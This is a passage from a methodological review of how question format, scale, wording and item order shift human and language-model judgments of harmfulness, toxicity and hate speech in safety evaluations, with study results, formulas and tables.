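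In the 2023 experiment, which required raters to answer both questions, reversing the order for each tweet changed the hate speech share by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.3 here. The tweets and raters differed, but this suggests that skipping was the main problem. A safety questionnaire that asks "Is this answer unsafe?" and follows every yes with questions about category and severity gives raters the same incentive to say no.

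#### The tweets that came before

Changing the preceding tweets had a larger effect. Eckman and colleagues report that raters labelled a middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing less hateful tweets, and 33% of the time after seeing more hateful ones. This 18-point gap is more than twice the largest gap between layouts in the 2023 experiment. Range-frequency theory predicts such a gap, because a tweet ranks higher when it is the worst so far than when it follows several worse ones.

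Raters' labels may also change as they work through a batch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, reanalysed the 2023 labels and estimated that the fiftieth tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive language. Fatigue could explain this, but all the raters of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so a chance pattern in that order could also have contributed. Beck and colleagues recommend randomising the order, which stops such effects from consistently favouring particular items but doesn't remove them.

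### Choosing between items

Comparing items avoids some of these problems. A rater who has become used to insults may no longer call a moderate one offensive, but can still say it is worse than a friendly comment.

Comparing every pair of 6,000 items would take almost 18 million comparisons. *Best-worst scaling* needs far fewer judgments. The rater sees four items and picks the highest and the lowest on some quality. If the rater picks A as the most offensive of A, B, C and D, and D as the least, those two choices settle five of the six pairs, all except B against C.

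Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021), in *Ruddit*, used this method to score 6,000 comments from Reddit, a discussion website. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set, which makes 48 judgments per comment. The score is

score = (times chosen as most offensive − times chosen as least offensive) / number of judgments

A comment that raters chose as most offensive 30 times and least offensive 6 times would score (30 − 6) / 48 = 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

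To check reliability, Hada and colleagues randomly divided the judgments of each set into two halves, scored all the comments from each half, and correlated the results. Over 100 splits, Pearson's *r* averaged 0.88 and Spearman's rho 0.86. Scores from all 48 judgments should be more reliable than scores from half of them, and the standard correction, 2*r* / (1 + *r*), gives 0.94.

These figures slightly overstate how reliable the scores are. Both halves come from the same sets of four comments, so a comment that happened to appear with very mild ones looks offensive in both, and the correlation can't show whether other sets would have given the same scores. Hada and colleagues also excluded everyone who matched the researchers' own answers on less than 70% of a set of test questions, which removed some of the people who saw offensiveness differently.

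Best-worst scores also measure only how offensive a comment is relative to the others in the dataset. If all 6,000 comments had been polite, raters would still have had to pick a most offensive one in every set, and some comments would have scored close to 1. The method is suited to ranking comments. Estimating what share of them are offensive also requires a cut-off, which someone has to choose by reading comments near various scores.

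#### Ratings against choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared preferences inferred from separate ratings with direct choices for 500 pairs of chatbot responses. One group of 13 people rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 saw both responses and chose the better one or called them equal. Both groups were asked to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. In each format, the results combine three people's answers per item.

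| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats favoured the same response | 27.3% |
| Both formats gave a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favoured opposite responses | 14.2% |

The formats agreed on only 40.6% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues call this an inconsistency problem and stress that about 60% of the feedback depends on the format. Most of that 60% consists of pairs that tied in only one format. Ties were also the main difficulty when researchers compared Llama 70B's scores with GPT-4's choices. Outright reversals were much rarer but still common among pairs where both formats produced a winner, with the winner differing about a third of the time.

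It is hard to say whether format caused the reversals, because people disagree even when the format stays the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie against a winner as half. Under the same rule, the agreement between ratings and choices is 40.6 + 45.0 / 2 = 63.1%. Agreement was thus about the same when both the format and the people changed as when only the people changed. The comparison isn't exact, because two groups of three people should agree somewhat more than one person and a group of three, so format may have had some effect. But the 60% figure mostly reflects how hard it was to tell the responses apart.

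Two other results support the same conclusion. When people rated both responses side by side, each from 1 to 7, their ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs, so ratings and choices are no more inconsistent with each other than two kinds of ratings are. The formats conflicted mainly on pairs whose ratings were close.

Bansal and colleagues also asked some raters to explain their judgments. In one example, raters who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored each response separately penalized the denser one for not following the instructions. This is consistent with the view that different questions measure different things, but the examples don't establish a general rule, because the paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, with denser responses doing better in ratings.

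An experiment by Bansal and colleagues gives weak evidence that models do better when people judge them in the format used to train them. They trained one system on ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another on its choices, then had people compare each system's responses with those of an older OpenAI model. When people judged by choosing, the system trained on choices won 45.1% of the time and the one trained on ratings won 39.2%. When people judged by rating, the system trained on ratings was ahead by 0.7 points. With 553 test instructions, chance could just about explain the first gap, and the second is negligible.

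### How far raters differ within one format

Format effects are easier to judge when compared with how much people differ on the same question. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li and colleagues told their 100 raters to imagine that an AI assistant gives a helpful and accurate response to each prompt. As a check, they included six obvious prompts, and raters gave the harmful ones an average harmfulness rating of 92 out of 100 and the harmless ones 7. The main prompts were mostly borderline, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents.

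Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the average ratings for 100 of the prompts and compared its predictions for the other 50 with each person's ratings. The predictions were off by 25 points on average. The error fell to 20 points when they gave it the person's own 100 ratings instead, so raters have stable personal tendencies that the average conceals. Part of the 25 points is GPT-4.1's own error, so a typical rater differs from the group average by somewhat less than that.

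Traits such as education, politics and experience of online abuse are poor predictors of a person's ratings. They explained about 2% of the variation, or 7% when Li and colleagues included interactions between traits.

Even 25 points is much more than the 7-point differences between Kern and colleagues' layouts, although a rating out of 100 and a share of yes/no labels aren't the same kind of quantity. Slovic and Monahan's change of scale had a larger effect, moving the students' average by 32 points. Averaging more ratings reduces the error from differences between raters, but not the effect of format. If individual raters are typically off by 25 points, independently of each other, the average of three raters is off by about 25 / √3 = 14 points, and the average of 100 by about 2.5. A format that adds 7 points to every rating adds 7 points to the average, however many raters there are. So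 who the raters are probably matters more than the layout when three raters label a single item, but the layout can easily matter more for a prevalence estimate based on thousands of labels from hundreds of people.

### What a format shift does to preference data

When a change in format alters ratings but not their order, a rater's choices between answers stay the same, though the margins between ratings can change. In the earlier example of five answers about medication, the first group's ratings were 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and the second group's were 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 80%. A developer who keeps only pairs that differ by at least 10 points, to avoid training on near-ties, would keep seven of the ten pairs from the first group and all ten from the second.

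The scale also affects which cases get the same rating. A rater who puts the chance of harm at 50% in one case and 80% in another must circle "greater than 40%" for both on Slovic and Monahan's small-number scale, but can rate them differently on the 0–100% scale. If the chances are 1% and 3%, the rater will probably circle 0% for both on the 0–100% scale and lose a difference that the small-number scale would record.

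How much this matters depends on the training method. Bansal and colleagues trained on choices by minimizing

loss = −ln σ(*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *a* is the preferred response, *b* is the other one, and *g* is the score the model learns to assign. Only the direction of the preference enters the formula, so a change in margins has no effect. Ties have no direction, so Bansal and colleagues had to drop them. When they trained on ratings, the model learned to reproduce the numbers, so any shift in the level of the ratings would also shift its scores.

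#### Pooling two formats

Mixing ratings from two formats can create preferences that no rater holds. Suppose every rater thinks halving a dose for a week is riskier than adding a supermarket painkiller. The ratings below use matching points from the students' conversion table.

| Chatbot's advice | 0–100% scale | Small-number scale |
|---|---|---|
| Add a painkiller | 40% | 5% |
| Halve the dose | 60% | 15% |

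Within each column, the painkiller is safer. But if the painkiller's rating comes from the first scale and the rating for halving the dose comes from the second, a developer who ignores the scales will compare 40% with 15% and conclude that halving the dose is safer. If the scales are swapped, the developer will compare 5% with 60% and correctly conclude that the painkiller is safer, but greatly overestimate the margin.

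If a share *p* of all ratings comes from the first scale, and chance determines which scale each answer gets, the false preference occurs with probability

*p* × (1 − *p*)

Among pairs whose real difference is smaller than the shift between the formats, 25% of the preferences are false when the two scales are equally common, and 9% are false when one scale supplies nine tenths of the ratings. Collecting more data doesn't reduce this share. A developer can avoid the problem by pairing only ratings from the same format, or by converting the ratings to a common scale first.

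#### When the question itself changes

Neither remedy works if the two questions measure different things. A developer who pools judgments of likelihood with judgments of expected harm gets contradictory labels for pairs such as the headache answer and the stroke answer.

The loss formula determines what the model learns from these labels. If a share *q* of them favours the stroke answer, the loss is lowest when the stroke answer's score exceeds the headache answer's by

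ln(*q* / (1 − *q*))

With *q* at 0.5 the difference is zero, so the model learns to score the two answers as equally safe, although no rater thinks they are. With *q* at 0.7 the difference is 0.85 in favour of the stroke answer. How the model scores the stroke and headache answers therefore depends on how many raters happened to get each question.

### Which formats researchers have compared

Together, these experiments compare using one screen or two, different question orders, different neighbouring items, and ratings with choices. The 2022 experiment also varied whether raters could answer "don't know", an option whose value Beck considers still unclear. In the comparison of ratings with choices, raters had to weigh harmlessness alongside two other qualities.

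None of these experiments asked raters for a likelihood, so none compares "10%" with "10 out of 100", or a scale that has many small percentages with one that has few. They also don't compare likelihood with severity, or either with a risk score. Predicting how such a change would affect ratings of chatbot answers therefore requires extrapolating from research on patients, COVID-19 and avalanches. As in that research, raters may well give lower answers when they use counts, but the size of the effect is much harder to guess.

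## Whether language model judges change their ratings when the scale or wording changes

Most experiments on human raters compare only a few versions of a question, because each new version requires more raters and money. LLM judges are cheap to run, and a judge has no access to its earlier ratings unless the researcher puts them in the prompt. The same model can therefore rate the same items on dozens of scales.

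The results can be read as evidence that judges are robust, because their ratings stay close to human ratings with almost any reasonable scale and prompt, or that they are fragile, because rewording an instruction can more than double the share of answers that a judge calls harmful.

### The evidence that judges are robust

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate 521 short sentences for toxicity and 501 for sentiment (how positive or negative a sentence is). Each model used every combination of four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) and three prompts, which made 120 judge designs for each task. The shortest prompt gave little beyond the task and the scale, while the longest explained the points on the scale and included worked examples. People had already rated the sentences from 1 to 7, with fifteen raters for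 each toxicity sentence and ten for each sentiment sentence, so the researchers converted all the models' ratings to that scale.

They used two measures of error. If *j*ᵢ is the judge's rating of sentence *i*, *h*ᵢ is the average human rating, and *n* is the number of sentences, then

bias = Σ(*j*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ) / *n*

mean absolute error = Σ|*j*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ| / *n*

Bias is the judge's average error, with ratings that are too high counted as positive and ratings that are too low as negative. A judge that rates one sentence a point too high and another a point too low has a bias of 0 but a mean absolute error of 1.

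Across all 240 designs, the average absolute bias was 0.11 points, and only 7% of designs had a bias above 0.3, so nearly all the judges' ratings were about right on average. They were less accurate on individual sentences, with a mean absolute error of 0.37 for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. Some of that error is unavoidable because a judge that can only answer in whole numbers can't match a human average of 2.4. Rounding alone causes an error of about a quarter of a point per sentence.

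Two popular toxicity classifiers did worse, with biases of 0.82 and 1.03. The comparison is a little unfair, since at least one of them outputs the probability that a text is toxic rather than how toxic it is.

The sentences were also fairly easy to rate. A language model wrote them to cover a range of toxicity, and the researchers left out the most toxic ones to protect the human raters. A judge that does well on them might do less well on a long chatbot answer about medication.

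Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested which design choices affected the bias by comparing designs that differed in only one respect. The table shows how much each choice changed the bias, in points on the 1–7 scale.

| What changed | Toxicity, average | Toxicity, largest | Sentiment, average | Sentiment, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Prompt | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
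| Model | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.39 |

For toxicity, changing the scale affected the bias more than changing the model did, although Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the choice of model the dominant source of variance. Their description holds for sentiment. Most of the scale's effect on toxicity bias came from the −3 to 3 scale. Among the other scales, changing the scale moved the bias by 0.07 points on average and 0.29 at most, and the choice of model mattered about twice as much.

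#### Why judges over-rated toxicity from −3 to 3

Judges using the −3 to 3 scale rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, and the worst design was off by 0.76. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is because a zero in the middle of a scale suggests "neutral". The scale runs from −3 for a harmless sentence to 3 for a very toxic one, so 0 means moderately toxic. But a model might well rate a sentence about the weather 0, meaning no toxicity. Converted to the 1–7 scale, that 0 becomes a 4, which is three points too high. A judge that made this mistake on one sentence in ten would have a bias of 0.3, even if all its other ratings were accurate.

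Two other results fit this explanation. Longer prompts, which define the numbers, reduced the bias. For sentiment, where −3 is the opposite of 3 and a neutral sentence belongs at 0, the −3 to 3 scale had the same average bias as the 1–7 scale. So negative numbers seem to be a problem only when the quality has no negative side. Harm usually resembles toxicity in this respect, because an answer can't be safer than harmless, so a harm scale should probably start at 0 or 1.

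This mistake would affect the order of the ratings as well as their level, since a harmless sentence rated 0 would rank above a mild insult rated −1. But it can't have happened very often, because Krippendorff's alpha between judges and people, which falls if either the level or the order differs, averaged 0.91 for toxicity even with the shortest prompt.

### The evidence that judges are fragile

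Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, changed only the judge's prompt. Six chatbots responded to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled each response harmful or not harmful, using 12 different prompts.

All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. In half of them, Zhang told the judge to break the response into claims and check each one, and in the other half, to assess the response as a whole. In half of each group, Zhang also told the judge that it was a safety expert. For each of the four combinations, Zhang wrote three versions that were supposed to mean the same thing.

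The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 prompts. Most of this range came from rewording. Two prompts that both told the judge to act as an expert and check each claim gave 13.3% and 33.3%. Averaged over the six chatbots, the highest and lowest shares differed by 13.4 percentage points across all 12 prompts. They differed by 10.8 points across three wordings of the same prompt, for the combination of instructions and role where wording mattered most.

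Some changes in wording shifted the ratings for no obvious reason. The judge called 20.3% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful when the prompt opened with "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and 37.5% when it opened with "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". If anything, "potential harmfulness" should cover more responses. Zhang didn't run the same prompt twice to see how much the verdicts vary by chance, but random changes would mostly cancel out over 400 responses and couldn't produce a 17-point gap.

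#### How much of the swing is about copyright

Prompt wording mattered far more for some types of request than for others.

| Type of request | Number of requests | Average share harmful | Gap between highest and lowest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 points |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 points |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 points |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 points |
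| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 points |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 points |

For all six chatbots together, the share of harmful responses ranged from about 6% to 18%, depending on the prompt. Calculating roughly from these figures, copyright requests account for about four fifths of that range, though they make up only a quarter of the benchmark.

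The swing may come from the definition of harm in the prompts, which fits copyright badly. A chatbot that writes out a song's lyrics has done what the user asked, but lyrics aren't "actionable information" in the usual sense. Small differences in wording could easily change whether the judge treats lyrics as covered by the definition, which would shift the ratings of many responses at once. Zhang similarly suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether such responses are harmful. If so, the swing is due more to an unclear question than to instability in how the judge rates danger.

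For requests about weapons and hacking, the judge's ratings varied much less in absolute terms, but a gap of 4.3 points is still large when the average is only 5.5%. A developer checking whether a new model gives out more information about pathogens than the last one could easily mistake the effect of a different prompt for a change in safety.

#### What happened to the ranking

Zhang's prompts changed the level much more than the order of the chatbots. *Kendall's tau* compares two rankings by counting pairs:

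τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

*C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. Six chatbots make 15 pairs, so two rankings that differ on the order of one pair have a tau of (14 − 1) / 15 = 0.87. The average tau between Zhang's prompts was 0.89, so the rankings from two prompts typically differed on one pair of chatbots or none.

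DeepSeek V3 had the highest share of harmful responses with every prompt. The changes were among chatbots that were close together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer than GLM-5 with nine prompts, less safe with two and equally safe with one, and in the two reversals the gap was less than two points. (Claude was judging its own responses here, which may have affected its place.)

In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judge models, and the average tau fell to 0.74. The choice of judge model probably explains some of that fall, but each model had different prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts.

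#### Large shifts outside safety

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, report even larger shifts for models that label business texts. Changes in the wording of the concept, the framing of the context, the phrasing of the prompt and the choice of model moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. This range combines all of these changes, so it can't show the effect of only replacing a yes/no question with a rating from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100.

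### Yes/no questions and graded questions

Wan and colleagues give some indication of what happens when a harm question changes from yes/no to graded. They gave GPT-4o four judge prompts from published papers, each with the same 2,080 responses from two older Llama models. Half the responses came from an attack that adds a string of odd text to each request and seldom succeeds. The other half came from versions of the models altered so that they rarely refuse. The table shows the share of each half that the judge counted as harmful.

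| Judge prompt | Text attack | Altered models |
|---|---|---|
| Graded, no criteria | 4.6% | 89% |
| Yes/no, no criteria | 4.8% | 92% |
| Graded, with criteria | 6.2% | 94% |
| Yes/no, with criteria | 4.5% | 89% |

Verdicts of "harmful" were more common when a graded question stated the criteria for harm, but slightly less common when a yes/no question did. So there is no sign that one type of question is always stricter. The differences are also small, since 4.5% is 47 of the 1,040 responses and 6.2% is 65.

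Answer format alone can't explain the differences, because the prompts differed in other ways too. The graded prompt without criteria showed the judge the response but not the request, while the graded prompt with criteria asked for five separate safety scores, which were then averaged. As described earlier, changing only the cut-off on one of these graded scales had a larger effect, lowering the share from 4.6% to 1.3%.

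### Which features of a scale matter

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, varied the scale much more systematically. GPT-5-mini graded the same answers on 13 scales, using a prompt in which only the lowest and highest permitted scores changed. The researchers converted each score to a 0–100 scale with

converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

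The judge rated the answers for quality, not harm, but the results show which features of a scale can affect a judge's ratings. The table gives average scores for the same 500 answers to difficult user requests from the Arena-Hard benchmark.

| Feature | Scale | Average converted score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison scale | 0 to 5 | 97.4 |
| More points | 0 to 10 | 93.3 |
| Many more points | 0 to 1000 | 93.9 |
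| Starts above zero | 3 to 15 | 94.3 |
| Symmetric around zero | −5 to 5 | 97.6 |
| Narrow | 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 |
| Narrow, with unusual ends | 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 |

Changing the scale from 0–5 to 0–10 lowered the average rating by about four points, perhaps because a judge can give a slightly flawed answer a 9 instead of choosing between full marks and a 4. Lengthening the scale further made no difference, and starting it at 3 instead of 0 didn't matter much. The symmetric scale gave almost the same result as 0–5, which is consistent with Vaugrante and Hagendorff's explanation, since an answer can be bad, neutral or good.

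Narrow scales changed the ratings most. When Kim and colleagues kept the bottom of a scale at 0.74 and raised the top from 1.48 to 15.74, the share of ratings that differed by more than 10 converted points from those on a 0–100 scale fell from 16.0% to 9.6%.

#### Favourite numbers

The exact ends of a scale can matter more than its width. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, 16.0% of ratings differed from the 0–100 ratings by more than 10 points, compared with 81.5% on an equally wide scale from 6.2 to 7.2.

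The raw scores suggest this happened because the judge picked a familiar round number near the top of the scale without adjusting fully to where the top was. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, it answered 7.0 in 58.5% of cases. It apparently used this as a top mark, or close to one, but 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100 on that scale, compared with 100 on the 6.0–7.0 scale.

Telling the judge to give the maximum to a perfect answer reduced the share of ratings on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed from the 0–5 ratings by more than 10 points. This share fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on Arena-Hard, where the quality of an answer is a matter of opinion. A safety evaluation would not use a 6.2–7.2 scale, but a model may also favour certain numbers on a scale from 1 to 7 or 0 to 100. If it does, moving a cut-off from just below one of those numbers to just above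 it will greatly change the prevalence estimate.

#### How much is noise

On the 12 scales other than 0–5, an average of 14.2% of ratings differed from the 0–5 rating by more than 10 points. Some of those differences would probably have occurred without any change of scale. In other experiments by some of the same researchers, GPT-5-mini gave 17% to 27% of items a different score when it rated them again with the same five-point prompt. Those experiments used different tasks and prompts, so one can't simply subtract one figure from the other. But a researcher who finds that a judge rates an item differently after a change of scale should first check how often its ratings change when the prompt stays the same. The shifts in average ratings are more convincing evidence that the scale matters, because random variation would mostly cancel out.

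The effect of the scale also depends on the judge. When the scale changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's ratings and 12.7% of GPT-5.4's shifted by more than 10 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, 99.1% did. Larger models' ratings usually changed less, though not in every model family.

The effect on ranking was much smaller. Kim and colleagues had the judge grade eight systems' answers on six scales. On Arena-Hard, the 0.74–1.48 scale lowered the average score by 9.8 points, but the systems ranked in the same order on every scale (tau = 1.00). Even a bad scale therefore did not affect the ranking, as long as the researcher used it for all the systems.

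### Reversed numbering

Some safety scales give the highest number to the most harmful answer, and others give it to the safest. If a judge follows the scale's labels, the direction of the numbers shouldn't affect its judgments. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by reversing scales, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5. A judge that gave an answer 4 on the normal scale should give it 2 on the reversed one, since 6 − 4 = 2.

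Seven judges rated items from five benchmarks, once with the reversed scale and twice with the normal one. Repeating the normal scale shows how often a judge agrees with itself when nothing changes. The measure is

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between normal and reversed runs

where agreement is the share of items that get exactly the same score after conversion. On a set of article summaries, GPT-4o mini repeated its own score 90.1% of the time on the normal scale, but gave the matching score on the reversed scale only 65.2% of the time. Its deficit was therefore 24.9 points. GPT-5.4, a newer model, had a deficit of 4.2 points on the same summaries.

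Reversing the numbers produced a deficit of more than 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and the deficit was never negative. Larger models did not always do better. The larger of two Qwen models had a larger deficit than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks. In a benchmark that tests several abilities, each with its own scoring criteria, safety was the second most affected ability.

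Because the deficit counts exact matches, it can't show whether the judge became stricter or put the items in a different order. The rankings of systems give some evidence about order. On the benchmark of several abilities, five of the seven judges ranked the systems identically in both scale directions. GPT-4o mini repeated 94% of its individual scores when the scale stayed the same, but its rankings from the two directions had a tau of only 0.29. Reversing the scale changed which systems it rated higher, and a table converting scores between the scales could not correct that.

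Kim and colleagues suggest averaging a judge's normal and reversed scores. This slightly improved agreement with human ratings of individual items in 13 of 14 cases. However, averaging any two ratings reduces noise, and reversing one of them may not add much. When they compared mixed averages with averages of two normal ratings and of two reversed ratings, the mixed average didn't reliably beat both in any of 20 tests.

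### Whether 0 to 5 is the best scale

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items on three common scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each, including ToxiGen, a set of statements that may be toxic. Averaged over all the tasks, the models' ratings agreed most closely with people's on the 0–5 scale and least closely on the 0–10 scale.

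Li and colleagues measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, which is lower when two raters differ in level, even if they agree on order. Suppose a person rates three answers 1, 2 and 3, and a model rates them 2, 3 and 4. An ordinary correlation is 1, but this coefficient is 0.67. Better agreement on the 0–5 scale could therefore reflect closer levels, closer order, or both. The students changed scales too, so part of the improvement may come from changes in their ratings.

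The best scale also depended on the task. Each model rated toxic statements quite consistently across scales, but was much less consistent on open-ended questions such as how good a summary is. Researchers rating toxicity therefore have less to gain from choosing 0–5 than the overall result suggests.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a small advantage for finer scales instead. Their judges' mean absolute error, averaged over toxicity and sentiment, was 0.51 points on the 1–7 scale and 0.43 on the 0–100 scale. Rounding may explain this. Their 1–7 scale allowed only whole numbers, while Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so their judges could give a 3.5 even on a coarse scale. If so, the number of available answers matters more than whether the scale ends at 5 or 100.

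### Why both readings can be right

A judge can be accurate on average and still give very different prevalence estimates with different prompts. If a change of format moves every rating by a small amount, then approximately

change in prevalence = share of items per scale point near the cut-off × shift in points

Suppose 20% of items lie within one point of the cut-off on the side that the shift affects. A shift of 0.11 points, the average bias in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results, would change the prevalence estimate by about 2 percentage points. A shift of 0.93, the largest they found from changing the scale, would change it by about 19. If only 2% of items are that close to the cut-off, even the larger shift changes the estimate by about 2 points.

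Zhang's results follow this pattern. The same judge and the same 12 prompts produced a 24.2-point range for DeepSeek V3 but only a 2.1-point range for GPT-4.1, whose responses were presumably rarely borderline. Wan and colleagues found something similar when they compared their four judge prompts with four other automatic methods. The eight methods disagreed on only 112 of the 1,040 responses to the text attack.

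Borderline items are so sensitive partly because of how a model chooses its answer. As Camuffo and colleagues describe, a model gives every possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. If the only options are "harmful" and "not harmful", then at the usual setting the probability of "harmful" depends on the gap between the two scores and follows the same curve as the Rasch model for human raters. If the scores are equal, a new wording that raises the score for "harmful" by 1 raises its probability from 50% to 73%. If "harmful" is already 5 points ahead, the same change raises it only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The process is more complicated for the many judges that write out their reasoning before answering, but they too should be easiest to sway when the case is close.

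The choice of measure can also make the same judge look robust or fragile. In another experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models decide whether answers to 600 very hard exam questions were correct. The judges had access to the right answers and were accurate 96.5% of the time. Accepting wrong answers accounted for 81% of their mistakes with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. But the share of all answers that judges called correct fell by only about 2 percentage points, because mistakes were so rare.

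In the same experiment, judges that differed only in which model they used disagreed on 4.1% of all the answers, but on 36.5% of the 47 that the researchers classed as ambiguous. This gap is partly due to the definition of ambiguity, because an answer counted as ambiguous when fewer than 90% of the judge designs agreed about it.

The two main experiments also tested different things. Vaugrante and Hagendorff made their prompts more detailed but never compared different wordings with the same amount of detail, and that kind of rewording produced most of the rating swings Zhang found. Zhang tested wording on only one judge model and never changed the scale. It is quite possible that judges' ratings change little when the scale goes from 1–7 to 0–100 but a lot when "assess" becomes "determine". Zhang also had no human labels, so one of the 12 prompts might produce ratings close to human judgment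 while the rest don't.

The average bias over hundreds of judge designs is also a poor guide to the bias of any single design, and most safety evaluations use only one model, one prompt and one scale. The worst toxicity design has a bias of 0.76 points, compared with an average of 0.11, and a researcher who happened to choose it could not detect this bias from the ratings alone.

Using several judge models reduces this risk. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the ratings of three judges with different models and varying prompts and scales, the toxicity bias fell by 35%. Averaging three scales for a single model, without the −3 to 3 scale, reduced it by only 5%, so most of the benefit comes from using different models.

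For prevalence estimates, Zhang suggests reporting the range across several prompts. Having people label a sample of the items on which the prompts disagree would also help, since those items determine the estimate. If most of them are song lyrics, the researcher can add a rule about copyright to the prompt, or report copyright separately from weapons and hacking.

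## Whether language model judges shift in the same way as people

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* provides the closest comparison between people and models. Reiter, Kern and colleagues gave seven language models the 3,000 tweets that people had labelled for hate speech and offensive language under five layouts. Changing the task design also shifted the models' labels, but often in different directions for different models.

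The models labelled every tweet under 12 designs. They gave the two labels in one prompt, with either label first, or in two separate prompts. They saw tweets one at a time or in groups of six, and gave labels with or without a confidence score. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same across designs. Each model labelled the tweets three times under each design, which produced about 756,000 labels of each kind.

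A model's labels had a median kappa of 0.91 across repeated runs of the same design, but 0.76 across different designs. Random variation explains little of that drop, because Reiter and colleagues compared the most common label from each design's three runs. Agreement with the majority human label was lower still, at 0.54. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

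### Why repeating a prompt doesn't reveal the problem

To find out where this range came from, Reiter and colleagues treated each prevalence estimate as a sum:

estimate = overall average + model + design + interaction + run

The table shows the typical size of each source of variation, as a standard deviation in percentage points. The design term is the average effect of a design across all the models, and the interaction term is that design's additional effect on a particular model. The run term is the variation between a model's repeated runs of the same task. The table also includes sampling error, which comes from using a sample of only 3,000 tweets.

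| Source | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Run | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Design and interaction | 5.60 | 5.72 |
| Model | 3.25 | 6.93 |

Because the four sources of error are independent, their combined standard error for offensive language is √(0.75² + 0.36² + 5.60² + 3.25²) = 6.5 points. The margin of error is ±12.8 points with all four sources, compared with ±1.5 for sampling error alone.

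Repeating a prompt changes only the run term. The model and design terms stay the same, so repetition can't show how large they are. A researcher who ran one prompt a hundred times would get estimates that typically differed by less than half a point, and could easily conclude that the estimates were precise. Labelling more tweets with the same prompt doesn't help either, since it reduces only the sampling error.

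The models' confidence scores were more informative than repetition. When one tweet's label changed with the design and another's didn't, GPT-5.4 was less confident about the first in about 93% of such pairs, although for some other models the figure was only about 70%. Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence scores can't replace a comparison of designs. This is right for prevalence estimates, because a researcher can't tell from a low score which label the tweet would get under another design. The scores could still help a researcher choose which tweets people should check, but asking for them raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 percentage points.

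### Whether models are more sensitive than people

None of the layouts shown to people included a confidence question, so Reiter and colleagues compared them with the six model designs that also lacked one. Across designs, the models' prevalence estimates had a standard deviation of 4.6 points for offensive language and 5.1 for hate speech. For people, the figures were 3.3 and 2.7. Design therefore seemed to affect the models' estimates 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech.

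These ratios partly reflect the comparison of single models with a crowd of people. Each human figure averages over many people, so if a layout makes some of them stricter and others more lenient, the effects mostly cancel out. The model figures include each model's individual reaction in full. For example, showing tweets in groups of six raised the share of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four. A rough calculation from the average effect of each design choice gives a standard deviation of about 3.5 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. A crowd of seven models would therefore be about as sensitive as the human crowd for offensive language and less sensitive for hate speech.

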